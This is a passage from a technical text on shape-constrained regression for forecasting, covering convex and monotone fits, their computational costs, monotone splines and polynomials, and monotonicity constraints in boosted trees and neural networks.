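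An additive model, which sums a separate effect for each predictor, cannot let the effect of one predictor depend on another. Suppose sales are 100 in an ordinary month, 110 with advertising, 120 with a discount and 170 with both, because advertising tells customers about the discount. These values respect the partial order, so isotonic regression on both predictors reproduces them exactly. In the additive model, advertising must add the same amount with or without a discount. Its least-squares fit is 90, 120, 130 and 160, which is wrong by 10 in every case and too low for the month with both.

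The error can be much larger when many predictors reinforce each other. In one simulation by Luss and colleagues, the response was the product of eight predictors, each equal to 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, plus noise with a standard deviation of 8. On new data, the root mean squared error was 8.30 for isotonic regression, close to the noise level, and 10.90 for a linear regression. They did not test a sum of monotone functions, but it could have done little better than the linear regression. For a product of independent predictors, the best sum of single-predictor functions is linear, and its error here would be about 10.8.

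If a forecaster expects only two predictors to interact, such as the discount and advertising, the model can use one partial-order surface for those two and a separate monotone function for each remaining predictor. Back-fitting works as before, except that updating the surface requires one of the slower algorithms.

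## Convex regression and the cost of its pairwise constraints

A monotone fit needs inequalities only between comparable observations, and many of those follow from others. A convex fit in several predictors needs two inequalities for every pair of observations, which is 999,000 for 1,000 observations and about ten billion for 100,000. Most research on computing convex fits is about how to avoid handling the full list of inequalities.

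With several predictors, the chord condition must hold in every direction, which is stricter than convexity in each predictor separately. The product $x_1x_2$ is linear, and therefore convex, in each predictor when the other is fixed. But along the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) it rises from 0 to 0.25 and falls back to 0, so the chord lies below the surface. A forecaster who expects a discount and an advertising campaign to multiply each other's effect should not require joint convexity.

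### A plane through every observation

With one predictor, convexity is a condition on the slopes between neighbours. Points scattered over several dimensions have no left and right neighbours, so the programme uses a different property. At every point of a convex surface, some plane touches the surface there and lies on or below it everywhere else. Let the plane at observation j have height $f_j$ at $x_j$ and a slope vector $g_j$, which contains one slope per predictor. The programme is then

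$$\text{minimise } \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i \ge f_j + g_j\cdot(x_i-x_j) \ \text{ for all } i\ne j$$

The dot means multiplying each slope by the difference in its predictor and adding the products. Each inequality requires the fitted value at observation i to lie on or above the plane through the fitted value at observation j. With d predictors, the problem has n(d + 1) unknowns (n fitted values and nd slopes) and n(n − 1) inequalities.

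The values and slopes of any convex function satisfy these inequalities. Conversely, any solution of the programme gives a convex function, by the rule

$$\hat f(x)=\max_{j}\ \{f_j+g_j\cdot(x-x_j)\}$$

A maximum of planes is always convex. At $x_i$, the plane of observation i has height $f_i$ and the inequalities keep every other plane at or below that height, so the maximum is exactly $f_i$. Mazumder, Choudhury and colleagues (2015) use this argument in *A Computational Framework for Multivariate Convex Regression and its Variants* to show that the finite programme finds the best fit among all convex functions. To forecast at a new point, the forecaster evaluates all n planes there and takes the highest value.

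A convex fit can be made monotone by constraining the signs of its slopes. If sales should rise with advertising, every plane must have a nonnegative slope for advertising. The maximum of such planes then never falls as advertising increases. This adds one sign condition per observation for each predictor whose effect has a known direction. Lin, Sun and Toh (2021), in *An augmented Lagrangian method with constraint generation for shape-constrained convex regression problems*, also treat upper and lower limits on steepness as restrictions on the slope vectors.

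### Forecasts that the data do not determine

The objective contains the fitted values but not the slopes, and with few observations the slopes can be almost arbitrary. In the partial-order example, with five observations and the second predictor z = (1, 3, 1, 2, 3), only observation 4 lies between others, halfway between observations 3 and 5 on both predictors. Its value of 2 is below their average of 5.5, as convexity requires. A convex surface can therefore pass through all five points, whereas the convex fit on x alone had a squared error of 14.7.

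The forecast point x = 3.5, z = 2.5 is a weighted average of observations 2, 4 and 5, with weights 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, so a convex surface through the data cannot be higher there than 2 + 1 + 7/6, or about 4.17. There is no lower limit, because the surface can drop arbitrarily steeply between the observations when no observation lies beyond the drop to constrain it. The forecast therefore depends on which slopes the solver happens to return.

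Convex regression overfits more as predictors are added, because fewer observations then lie between others. When Mazumder and colleagues fitted 100 noisy observations of a sum of ten squared predictors, the fit reproduced the noisy data almost perfectly. They recommend an upper limit on the length of each slope vector, which the forecaster tunes by cross-validation, comparing errors on held-back parts of the data. A related remedy adds the squared slopes to the objective, multiplied by a penalty weight ρ.

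Theory sometimes supplies limits on the slopes of a convex fit. For example, the price of an option on a weighted basket of shares is convex in the share prices, and its slope with respect to each share price lies between zero and that share's weight. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues with five shares and 200 observations, imposing these limits cut the mean squared error from 55.6 to 0.41. With 600 observations, the error was 0.60 with the limits and still 74.1 without them.

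### Why one predictor is so much cheaper

Convex regression with one predictor needs only n − 2 inequalities, because the rest follow from them. Take three observations in the order $x_j<x_k<x_i$, and suppose the programme contains only the inequalities between neighbours. The two inequalities between j and k are

$$f_k\ge f_j+g_j(x_k-x_j), \qquad f_j\ge f_k+g_k(x_j-x_k)$$

Adding the two inequalities between j and k gives $(g_k-g_j)(x_k-x_j)\ge 0$, so the slope at k is at least the slope at j. The inequality between k and i is $f_i\ge f_k+g_k(x_i-x_k)$. It still holds if we replace $g_k$ with $g_j$, which is no larger. Adding $f_k\ge f_j+g_j(x_k-x_j)$ then gives the missing inequality, $f_i\ge f_j+g_j(x_i-x_j)$. Repeating the argument extends this to points any distance apart. The argument works because k lies on the straight line from j to i, which rarely happens with two or more predictors.

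Each of the n − 2 inequalities involves only three neighbouring values, so an interior-point solver that exploits this takes O(n) operations per iteration, as for the monotone fit.

Some special algorithms avoid a general solver. Durfee, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Second-Order Shape-Constrained Function Fitting*, fit a convex function that minimises the largest error instead of the sum of squares. Their algorithm tests whether any convex function lies within a distance L of every observation. It scans the data from left to right, tracking all pairs of function value and incoming slope that are still possible. These pairs form a polygon, which takes constant time per observation to update on average. Repeating the test while halving the range for L finds the smallest L to within ε in O(n log(U/ε)) steps, where U is the range of the responses times the largest weight.

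With equal weights they give a simpler O(n) algorithm. The problem is easy because raising the greatest convex minorant of the data by half its largest gap to the data gives an optimal fit. For the five observations, the minorant has the values (1, 1.33, 1.67, 2, 7), and its largest gap is 4.67, at x = 2. Raising it by half that gap gives a largest error of 2.33. No convex function can do better, because the second observation lies 4.67 above the line from the first to the fourth. The least-squares fit of these points has a largest error of 2.8. The maximum-error fit is a poor substitute for least squares when the data contain outliers, since a single extreme value can shift the whole curve.

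### What a general solver can handle

A standard interior-point solver handles the multivariate programme like any other quadratic programme. With n observations and d predictors, it needs at least on the order of n³(d + 1)³ steps, according to *Smooth Strongly Convex Regression* (Simonetto, 2020), which describes problems with more than 200 observations as hard in practice. For 10,000 observations and five predictors, that is 216 trillion steps, or two and a half days at a billion steps per second. Memory often runs out first. In *A penalized method for multivariate concave least squares* (Keshvari, 2016), the commercial solver MOSEK, running on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, failed somewhere between 100 and 150 observations with four predictors.

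Keshvari solved larger problems by moving the pairwise inequalities into the objective as a heavy penalty on squared violations. The same solver then handled 700 observations in four to eleven minutes, depending on the version. That is enough for monthly but not hourly data.

### Splitting the programme into small steps

Mazumder and colleagues keep all the inequalities but never solve the whole programme at once. Their method, the alternating direction method of multipliers, introduces an extra unknown $\eta_{ij}$ for each pair. It stands for the height of plane j above the fitted value at i, which must not be positive. A penalty and a multiplier for each pair push $\eta_{ij}$ towards the height that the current planes imply. Each pass then has four steps:

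1. Update each slope vector by an ordinary regression with d coefficients. The n regressions are independent of one another, and the matrices they need can be inverted once at the start.
2. Update the fitted values with an explicit formula.
3. Update each $\eta_{ij}$ and replace it with zero if it is positive.
4. Adjust each multiplier in proportion to the remaining mismatch.

Each pass takes O(n²) steps when d is small, and the number of passes depends on the accuracy required. On 3,449 records of power-plant emissions with four predictors, the method took 76 seconds at the loosest tolerance and 40 minutes at the strictest. Splitting the unknowns into three groups does not guarantee convergence in general, though it converged in all the paper's tests. The paper also describes a two-group version that is guaranteed to converge.

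Simonetto notes that O(n²) steps per pass is the least one can expect while the programme contains O(n²) constraints. Simonetto's splitting method achieves this for smoother fits whose curvature stays between two chosen limits. A method that takes fewer steps per pass has to leave out constraints.

### Adding constraints only when they are violated

Most of the inequalities are slack at the solution, since a plane that touches the surface at one point is usually far below it elsewhere. Chen and Mazumder (2020), in *Multivariate Convex Regression at Scale*, expect a number of inequalities proportional to n to be enough, by analogy with the one-predictor case. The necessary inequalities aren't known in advance, so constraint generation solves the programme with a small subset, adds some of the inequalities that the solution violates, and solves again.

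A fit that is optimal under a subset of the inequalities and satisfies all the others is also optimal for the full programme, because dropping inequalities cannot raise the smallest achievable error.

Bertsimas and Mundru (2021), in *Sparse Convex Regression*, used this idea, also known as the cutting-plane method, and solved the reduced programmes with the commercial solver Gurobi. According to Lin and colleagues, it took about an hour and 11 rounds for 100,000 observations with ten predictors, and about seven hours with 100 predictors. Luo and Gao (2025), in *Sparse Convex Quantile Regression*, adapted a cutting-plane method to convex quantile fits.

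Most of the computation at this scale goes into solving each reduced programme accurately and searching up to ten billion inequalities in each round. Without an accurate solution, the algorithm may misjudge which inequalities are violated.

Lin and colleagues solve the reduced programmes faster with an augmented Lagrangian method. It replaces the inequalities with a penalty on violations and gives each inequality a multiplier. After each minimisation, the multiplier of a violated inequality rises in proportion to the violation, so the violations shrink without a very large penalty. A form of Newton's method does each minimisation quickly because only the currently active inequalities affect its equations. Since the reduced programmes take little time to solve, the algorithm can add many violated inequalities at once and finish in three to five rounds.

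On 5,000 observations with two predictors, the solver took 288 seconds with all the inequalities and 28 seconds with constraint generation. On 100,000 observations with ten predictors, it took 1,625 seconds. Searching for violated inequalities and checking optimality took nearly half of that time.

Chen and Mazumder speed up the search for violated inequalities. Their algorithm draws a random sample of the inequalities, adds the most violated of these to the reduced programme, and solves the early programmes only roughly. The search then takes on the order of nd steps per round instead of n²d. With ten predictors and 100,000 observations, the algorithm took between 40 seconds and 14 minutes on one processor with 8 gigabytes of memory. The time depended on the sampling rule and the slope penalty, and a weaker penalty made the problem harder.

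| Method | Observations | Predictors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General solver, in Keshvari's test | about 100 | 4 | fails beyond this size |
| Splitting, Mazumder and colleagues | 3,449 | 4 | 76 seconds to 40 minutes |
| Cutting planes, Bertsimas and Mundru | 100,000 | 10 | about 1 hour |
| Augmented Lagrangian, Lin and colleagues | 100,000 | 10 | 27 minutes |
| Random selection, Chen and Mazumder | 100,000 | 10 | 40 seconds to 14 minutes |

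These times are from 2015 to 2021, on different machines and at different tolerances, so they show the scale each method reached but can't be used to rank the methods. Chen and Mazumder solved the version with a slope penalty, which is easier, and stopped once the objective was within 5% of the best value they had found. In their tests, the cutting-plane method either failed to reach that target within four hours or ran out of memory at 30,000 and 100,000 observations. Lin and colleagues object that the random method's solutions are not guaranteed to satisfy the optimality conditions.

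If each fit takes half an hour, a rolling test with twelve refits would take more than five hours for each slope limit tested. But many practical data sets are much smaller. Lin and colleagues fitted wages as a function of education and experience on 857 averaged observations in under a minute, and a production function on 250 records from the Chilean plastics industry in under three seconds.

### Keeping only the nearest observations

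Constraint generation still has to search the full list of constraints, or at least sample from it. Senapati and Blanchet (2026), in *Convex Regression at Scale*, ask how much of the list a forecaster can delete in advance without slowing the fall in error as data accumulate. They keep the inequality between plane j and observation i only if i is among the K observations nearest to j, which leaves nK inequalities instead of n(n − 1). Keshvari describes a 2013 method by Lee and co-authors that also chose constraints by distance, but as steps towards the full solution, whereas Senapati and Blanchet solve the reduced programme once and use the result.

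Their programme also contains a slope penalty, an upper limit on each slope vector and a limit on the fitted values. The forecast is still the maximum of all n planes, so the fitted function is convex whatever K is. However, a distant plane that no inequality constrains can rise above the fitted value at some observation, making the forecast there higher than the fitted value.

The first theorem covers any convex function with bounded values and slopes. For more than four predictors, it is enough for K to grow as

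$$n^{2(d-1)/(2d-1)}$$

apart from a constant and logarithmic factors. The proven upper bound on the risk is then of the same order as for the full fit. A second theorem covers strongly convex functions, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so have no straight stretches. For these, $n^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ neighbours are enough.

With five predictors and 100,000 observations, the exponents are 8/9 and 6/7. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each plane keeps about 28,000 of its 99,999 inequalities in the general case and about 19,000 in the strongly convex case. For other numbers of predictors, the same calculation gives:

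| Predictors | Neighbours kept, any convex function | Neighbours kept, strongly convex function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 600 | about 15,000 |
| 3 | about 5,200 | about 14,000 |
| 5 | about 28,000 | about 19,000 |
| 10 | about 55,000 | about 38,000 |

The numbers in the first two rows are larger in the strongly convex column because that theorem has a stronger guarantee, that the reduced and full programmes usually have the same solution. A forecaster who only wants the error rate can use the smaller number, since strongly convex functions are also convex.

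The logarithms matter at this size. If we restore them and set the unknown constant to one, the formula for five predictors gives more than 99,999 neighbours in the general case, which saves nothing, and about 46,000 in the strongly convex case. The theorem describes growth for large n and is little help in choosing K for a particular data set.

### Why the error rate survives

The proof for general convex functions extends the chain argument from one predictor. It recovers a missing inequality between two distant observations by combining the inequalities that the programme kept in both directions along a path of short steps between them. With one predictor the path is straight and the chain gives the missing inequality exactly, but with several predictors the path zigzags and each sideways step adds a small error. As the number of neighbours K grows, the path can be closer to a straight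 line, so the total error falls.

The reduced solution then violates the deleted inequalities only slightly. Mixing in a small amount of a fixed convex quadratic removes the violations, because the quadratic satisfies those inequalities with a margin. The result is a feasible solution of the full programme that is close to the reduced one. Senapati and Blanchet use it to bound the distance between the two fits, and the bound is of the same order as the full fit's own error.

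For strongly convex functions the argument is more direct. A plane that touches a curved surface falls away from it with the square of the distance. If the curvature is at least m and the full fit is within ε of the true function everywhere, the inequality between two observations at distance r is slack by at least

$$\frac{m}{4}r^2-4\varepsilon$$

This is positive for every r above $4\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$. With m = 2, the curvature of a sum of squares, and ε = 0.01, only observations within 0.28 of each other can have active inequalities. Deleting slack inequalities does not change the best fit, so the reduced programme has the same solution as the full one if each observation's K nearest neighbours include every observation within that distance. Senapati and Blanchet prove that this happens with probability approaching one.

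Both theorems assume independent observations spread uniformly over a convex region. Forecasting data rarely meet these assumptions, because temperatures cluster around seasonal values and errors persist from one hour to the next. The V-shaped relation between load and temperature also consists of nearly straight stretches, so the general theorem applies to it rather than the stronger one.

### What the experiments found

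Senapati and Blanchet compared the reduced and full fits on simulated data with 250 to 3,000 observations, using 30 runs per setting. The true functions were a quadratic bowl, a bowl that is flat on one side, a maximum of randomly chosen planes, and a faceted approximation to the bowl. For each fit they measured the risk and divided it by the risk of the full fit. With 1,500 observations, some of the ratios were:

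| True function | Predictors | K = 19 | K = 81 | K = 348 | K = 501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bowl | 3 | 93.6 | 1.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic bowl | 5 | 129 | 1.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum of 10 planes | 3 | 1,330 | 3.84 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Maximum of 10 planes | 5 | 696 | 3.91 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Quadratic bowl | 15 | 0.816 | 0.958 | 1 | 1 |

Very small neighbourhoods are useless for three to five predictors. With K = 348 neighbours, which keeps 23% of the inequalities, the reduced fit was within 7% of the full one for all four functions. The formulas, again without constants and logarithms, give about 530 neighbours for the bowl with five predictors and about 670 for the planes. The experiments therefore needed fewer inequalities than the theorems suggest, so it may be possible to improve the theorems. Functions with sharp kinks needed the most neighbours. With 15 predictors, deleting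 most of the inequalities even lowered the risk for the bowl, which suggests that the full fit was a poor estimate there.

The experiments measure error, not running time, and stop at 3,000 observations, which the methods of 2021 could already handle in minutes. At 100,000 observations and five predictors, 28,000 neighbours would still leave 2.8 billion inequalities, far more than the one to five million that Lin and colleagues start with. Constraint generation spends much of its time searching, however, so the two ideas could be combined by limiting that search to the nearest neighbours.

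### Fewer planes or separate curves

Some methods only approximate the least-squares fit. One fixes a modest number of planes, say 20, and fits their maximum directly. The resulting optimisation problem is small but not convex, so an algorithm can stop at a solution that is not the best. In 2013 Lauren Hannah and David Dunson instead divided the observations into groups, fitted a plane to each group and took the maximum of the planes, which is fast but also approximate.

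If the fit is a sum of convex functions, one for each predictor, the programme can still be solved exactly without the pairwise constraints. Each function needs only the inequalities between neighbouring observations along its own predictor, so there are at most d(n − 2) inequalities for d predictors and n observations. With five predictors and 100,000 observations, that is 499,990 inequalities instead of about ten billion, and the computer can list them once it has sorted the data. As with sums of monotone functions, the effect of one predictor cannot depend on another, so the effect of cold weather on load cannot vary with the wind.

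## Monotone splines, polynomials and boosted trees

The monotone and convex fits so far are step functions or surfaces made of flat pieces. Many forecasting models are instead smooth curves or sums of decision trees. Forecasters can make these monotone too, but some methods guarantee the shape over the whole range of the predictors, while others guarantee it only at the points the computer checks. A method with the full guarantee may rule out good monotone fits.

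### A cubic that falls between the checks

Suppose a forecaster fits a cubic polynomial to the five observations (1, 6, 4, 2, 7) and requires f(1) ≤ f(2) ≤ … ≤ f(5). The solution of this quadratic programme is

$$f(x) = 4 + \tfrac12(x-3)^3 - \tfrac12(x-3)$$

The cubic's values at the five points are (1, 4, 4, 4, 7), the same as the isotonic fit, so no cubic that satisfies the inequalities can be closer to the data. Between the points, however, the curve falls from 4.19 at x = 2.42 to 3.81 at x = 3.58.

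Adding the four midpoints to the list of checks reduces the fall from 0.38 to about 0.04. A finer grid reduces it further, but each added grid point requires another inequality. This is good enough for many forecasts, though in this example some fall remains however fine the grid is.

### Splines

A spline is made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. Most programs write the curve as a weighted sum of B-splines, smooth bumps that are never negative and that each cover only a few neighbouring pieces. The slope of a cubic spline is also a weighted sum of such bumps, with weights proportional to the differences between the curve's neighbouring coefficients. If those coefficients are in increasing order, the slope is therefore never negative between the first and last knots. This condition takes only one linear inequality per pair of neighbouring coefficients.

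Forecasters can express the same restriction with I-splines, which are smooth steps that rise from 0 to 1. The curve is a constant plus a weighted sum of these steps. The weights are the differences between neighbouring B-spline coefficients, so the only requirement is that no weight is negative.

Ordered coefficients are sufficient for a monotone cubic spline but not necessary. For a single cubic piece on the interval from 0 to 1, let δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ be the differences between its four coefficients. The slope is

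$$f'(x) = 3\left[\delta_1(1-x)^2 + 2\delta_2\,x(1-x) + \delta_3x^2\right]$$

The coefficients (0, 1, 0, 1) are not in order, since δ₂ = −1, but the curve is still monotone. Its slope is 3(1 − 2x)², which is never negative and is zero only at x = ½. Ordered coefficients cannot produce this curve. They make all three terms of the slope nonnegative, so the slope could be zero at x = ½ only if every term were zero there, which would make the whole piece flat.

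The exact condition is that δ₁ and δ₃ are not negative and

$$\delta_2 \ge -\sqrt{\delta_1\delta_3}$$

When the two sides are equal, the slope is three times the square of $\sqrt{\delta_1}(1-x) - \sqrt{\delta_3}\,x$, which touches zero once. A lower δ₂ would push the slope below zero there. The square root makes the condition nonlinear, but a solver can handle it by introducing an extra unknown s with δ₂ + s ≥ 0 and

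$$\sqrt{(2s)^2 + (\delta_1-\delta_3)^2} \le \delta_1+\delta_3$$

The left side is the length of a vector and the right side is linear, so this is a second-order cone constraint. Standard solvers exist for problems with such constraints, which are called second-order cone programmes. *Shape Constraints with BsplineQuantReg* (Abbes, 2026) describes an R package that applies an exact condition of this kind to each piece of a cubic spline. Where repeated knots allow the spline to jump, the package guarantees monotonicity only on each continuous part, so the curve can still drop at the jump.

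Some shape constraints can be written as linear inequalities. The slope of a quadratic spline is linear between knots, so it is nonnegative everywhere if it is nonnegative at the knots. The second derivative of a cubic spline is also linear between knots, so a forecaster who wants a smooth convex curve of electricity load against temperature can fit a cubic spline and constrain its curvature only at the knots.

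The five observations show how much the choice of condition can matter. Each row of the table is the least-squares cubic under a different requirement, and the last row uses a single cubic piece from x = 1 to x = 5:

| Requirement | Fitted values | Squared error | Forecast at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 6, 4, 2, 7 | 0 | 26 |
| In order at the five points | 1, 4, 4, 4, 7 | 8 | 16 |
| Slope never negative from 1 to 5 | 1.29, 3.66, 4, 4.34, 6.71 | 11.1 | 13.1 |
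| Ordered B-spline coefficients | 2.12, 3.24, 4, 4.76, 5.88 | 17.8 | 7.7 |

With ordered coefficients, the cubic fits hardly better than the straight line, whose squared error is 19.6. The cubic is a single piece, though, which is an unfavourable case. With more knots, each coefficient affects a smaller part of the curve, so the ordered spline can follow a monotone function more closely.

### Polynomials with several predictors

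A polynomial in several predictors is nondecreasing in one of them if its slope in that predictor is nonnegative throughout a box, the set of points where every predictor lies between a lower and an upper limit. A computer cannot check the slope at infinitely many points, but it can look for an algebraic proof, such as a way to write the slope as a sum of squares of polynomials, which cannot be negative. For example, the monotone cubic in the table has the slope 1.015(x − 3)², which is a single square.

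Searching for such a proof is a convex problem. A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when $p(x) = z(x)^{T}Q\,z(x)$, where z(x) is a vector of products of powers of the predictors and Q is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Finding Q is a semidefinite programme, which is an optimisation problem over such matrices with linear constraints.

The method is exact for one predictor. A polynomial of even degree is nonnegative between a and b if and only if it equals s(x) + (x − a)(b − x)t(x), where s and t are sums of squares of limited degree. Georgina Hall's thesis, *Optimization over Nonnegative and Convex Polynomials With and Without Semidefinite Programming* (2018), uses this fact and a similar one for odd degrees to fit sums of single-predictor polynomials exactly.

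When predictors interact, some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Curmei and Hall (2020), in *Shape-Constrained Regression using Sum of Squares Polynomials*, therefore write the slope as

$$s_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{d} s_k(x)\,(u_k - x_k)(x_k - l_k)$$

where $l_k$ and $u_k$ are the limits of predictor k, and each s is a sum of squares of degree at most 2r. Any polynomial with such a slope is monotone throughout the box. For a small r the formula may exclude some monotone polynomials. Curmei and Hall prove that the fit converges to the best monotone polynomial of the chosen degree as r grows, but nobody knows in advance how large r has to be. In their tests with convex fits, raising r made little difference, and polynomials of degree four or six usually predicted best.

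The matrices grow quickly with the number of predictors. For a convex fit with r = 2, each matrix has 12 rows for two predictors, 168 for six and 660 for ten. Hall's thesis used only six of the 32 numerical features in a loan dataset, partly because the computer ran out of memory with too many features.

The number of observations does not affect the size of the programme, because the data appear only in the objective. Curmei and Hall compared their method with convex least squares on 2,000 to 10,000 simulated observations. The polynomial fits were much faster, and most of the least-squares runs reached the four-hour time limit. The least-squares program appears to be the one by Chen and Mazumder, who reported much shorter times, but for an easier version of the problem.

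Their comparison of prediction times is less informative, because they solved a new linear programme for every forecast from convex least squares. With 500 observations, such a forecast took about four minutes, whereas one from the polynomial typically took less than a hundredth of a second. Taking the highest of the 500 fitted planes would need only a few thousand multiplications and would also give a finite forecast outside the region the observations span.

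For forecasters who refit often, Curmei and Hall propose an update between full fits that needs less computation. It restricts the matrices to a simpler set around the previous solution, which turns the semidefinite programme into a linear or second-order cone programme. The updated curve still has the required shape, although a full refit might fit the data more closely.

### Which tests are hard

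The uncertainty about r reflects a real difficulty. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for every instance of it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, including many for which researchers have searched for decades. "Strongly" NP-hard means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small. Hall's thesis covers the test for monotonicity. Ahmadi and Hall (2018), in *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box*, and Ahmadi, Olshevsky and colleagues (2010), in *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems*, cover convexity, and Curmei and Hall cover fitting:

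| Question about a polynomial | Easy | Proved hard |
|---|---|---|
| Is it nondecreasing in a given predictor over a box? | degrees 1 and 2 | NP-hard at degree 3 |
| Is it convex over a box? | degrees 1 and 2 | strongly NP-hard from degree 3 |
| Is it convex everywhere? | degree 2 and all odd degrees | strongly NP-hard for even degrees from 4 |
| Can one with slopes between given limits fit the data to within a given error? | degrees 1 and 2 | strongly NP-hard from degree 3 |
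| Can one that is convex over a box do so? | degree 1, and degree 2 by a semidefinite programme | strongly NP-hard from degree 3 |

Limits on the slopes include monotonicity as a special case, with a lower limit of zero and no upper limit.

The proof for monotonicity starts from MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each node becomes a predictor that ranges from −1 to 1, so each corner of the box of possible values represents one division. For any number k, the thesis constructs a cubic whose slope in the first predictor, at each corner, is k minus the number of links between the groups. The slope is lowest at a corner, so the cubic is nondecreasing in that predictor exactly when no division has more than k links between its groups. A fast test for monotonicity would therefore solve MAX-CUT quickly.

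These results concern growing numbers of predictors, so they don't rule out exact tests for small models. Ahmadi and Hall note that a cubic is convex over a box if its matrix of second derivatives has no negative eigenvalue at any corner. A computer can check the 1,024 corners for ten predictors in well under a second, but fifty predictors give about 10¹⁵ corners.

### How a boosted tree stays monotone

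A regression tree splits the data with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the price is below $5, and forecasts a constant for each final group, or leaf. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The widely used boosting libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost all let the user constrain the forecast to only rise or only fall as a chosen predictor increases.

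Take the five observations again, with an increasing constraint and a single tree. A split between x = 4 and x = 5 gives leaf values of 3.25 and 7, which are in the right order, and reduces the squared error from 26 to 14.75. No other split does better, so the program keeps this one. Next it looks for a split of the left group, (1, 6, 4, 2):

| Split after | Left value | Right value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
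| x = 1 | 1 | 4 | allowed |
| x = 2 | 3.5 | 3 | rejected |
| x = 3 | 3.67 | 2 | rejected |

After the allowed split, the group (6, 4, 2) remains. Both ways of splitting it put the higher value on the left, so the program rejects them and stops with (1, 4, 4, 4, 7).

The program checks the order of the two values at each split, but later splits could undo it. For example, a later split of the left group might create a leaf above 7. The program therefore also passes bounds down the tree. In LightGBM's basic method, the bound is the midpoint of the two values, here 5.125. Every later leaf on the left must be at or below it, and every later leaf on the right must be at or above it.

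This makes the tree monotone everywhere, including at points without data. Two inputs that differ only in price take the same path until a split on price separates them, and the bound at that split keeps their forecasts in order. A sum of monotone trees is also monotone.

### Why the result is not the best monotone model

With one predictor, a single monotone tree equals the isotonic fit if it is fitted by least squares without a penalty on leaf values and grown until no allowed split remains. This is because the best allowed split always falls between two blocks of the isotonic fit.

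Boosting can lose accuracy even with one predictor, because each tree has to be monotone although only their sum needs to be. Suppose each tree makes one split. The first tree gives 3.25 up to x = 4 and 7 at x = 5. The second splits after x = 1 and changes the forecasts to (1, 3.81, 3.81, 3.81, 7.56). The last value is now too high, but lowering it relative to its neighbours would take a tree with a downward step, and the program rejects all such trees. The squared error stays at 8.42, compared with 8 for the isotonic fit. In practice, programs multiply each tree by a small learning rate such as 0.1, which usually reduces such overshoots.

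With several predictors, the bounds themselves can cause error. An example from Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, translates easily into sales. Suppose sales must rise with the discount but may vary freely by season. The first split gives 0.3 for small discounts and 0.6 for large ones. The second divides the large discounts into 0.5 for ordinary months and 0.8 for December. The true value for small discounts in December is 0.7, which respects the order because it is below 0.8. LightGBM offers three methods, and they set different upper bounds for this group:

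| Method | Upper bound | Forecast | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (the default) | 0.45, the first midpoint | 0.45 | no slowdown |
| Intermediate | 0.5, the lowest value on the other side | 0.5 | very slightly longer |
| Advanced | 0.8, the value for the same season | 0.7 | longer, up to about double in extreme cases |

The basic method never updates a bound. The intermediate method updates one lower and one upper bound per leaf as the tree grows, which requires searching the opposite branches after every split. The advanced method keeps separate bounds for different ranges of each predictor and can loosen a bound if a later split allows it.

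Error also arises because the program picks the split with the largest immediate gain, without accounting for how much its bounds will restrict later splits. This matters most near the top of the tree, where a bound affects many leaves. Auguste and colleagues therefore multiply the gain of constrained splits by a factor that depends on depth. If their penalty parameter is 2, the factor is zero on the first two levels, ½ on the third and ¾ on the fourth.

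Auguste and colleagues tested the methods on census records of 48,842 people, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The forecasts had to rise with age, education and working hours. Compared with the basic method, the best alternative reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training but by only about 0.1% at its best point. The intermediate method with the penalty did almost as well as the advanced one, so it seems worth trying first. They expect larger differences with larger trees.

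According to LightGBM's documentation, the program does not enforce monotone constraints when it fits straight lines inside the leaves, so a model with that option may not be monotone. XGBoost's histogram method can produce unnecessarily shallow trees under these constraints, according to the library's *Monotonic Constraints* page. The method considers only a limited number of thresholds, and the constraint may rule out all of them. Users can raise the number of bins to add more thresholds.

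Since version 3.4.0, XGBoost has also applied constraints to trees that forecast several quantities at once. If two leaves' values for one quantity are in the wrong order, XGBoost gives both leaves a common value for that quantity, clipped to the inherited bounds. For squared error without leaf penalties, the common value is the mean of the two groups combined, as in a merge by the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

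By default, CatBoost grows symmetric trees, in which all groups at the same depth split on the same condition. A split on price in a tree with 64 leaves therefore creates 32 pairs of leaves, and every pair has to be in order. The leaf values must be in order before CatBoost shrinks the model, which it does at every iteration, because multiplying all forecasts by the same positive number cannot change their order. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) nonetheless attributes CatBoost's monotonicity partly to this shrinkage. According to CatBoost's documentation, the constraints apply only to numerical predictors and only when training on a CPU. If the forecaster would otherwise use a graphics processor, the switch to a CPU can affect training time more than the choice of constraint method.

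### Monotone neural networks

A neural network repeatedly takes weighted sums and passes them through a simple function. If that function is nondecreasing and no weight on any path from a predictor to the output is negative, the forecast can never fall as the predictor rises. Like ordered spline coefficients, this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can exclude important shapes. If all weights are nonnegative and the simple function is the common hinge max(z, 0), the network is also convex, so it cannot represent diminishing returns. This would matter for the task described in *R&F-Inventory* (Peng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), where an advertising platform shows advertisers how many people they would reach at different budgets, and the curve should rise ever more slowly. Replacing the hinge with a function that levels off, such as the logistic curve, avoids the problem. Another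 option is to train the network without restrictions, then search for pairs of inputs with forecasts in the wrong order. Testing random pairs can find violations but cannot prove that there are none, while an exact search can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size.

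## How a shape constraint changes the error of a fit

A shape constraint never improves the fit to past data. Forecasters accept this because they hope to get closer to the true relation behind the noise. If the true relation satisfies the constraint, a short proof shows that the constrained fit is closer to it, at least at the observed points.

### The guarantee

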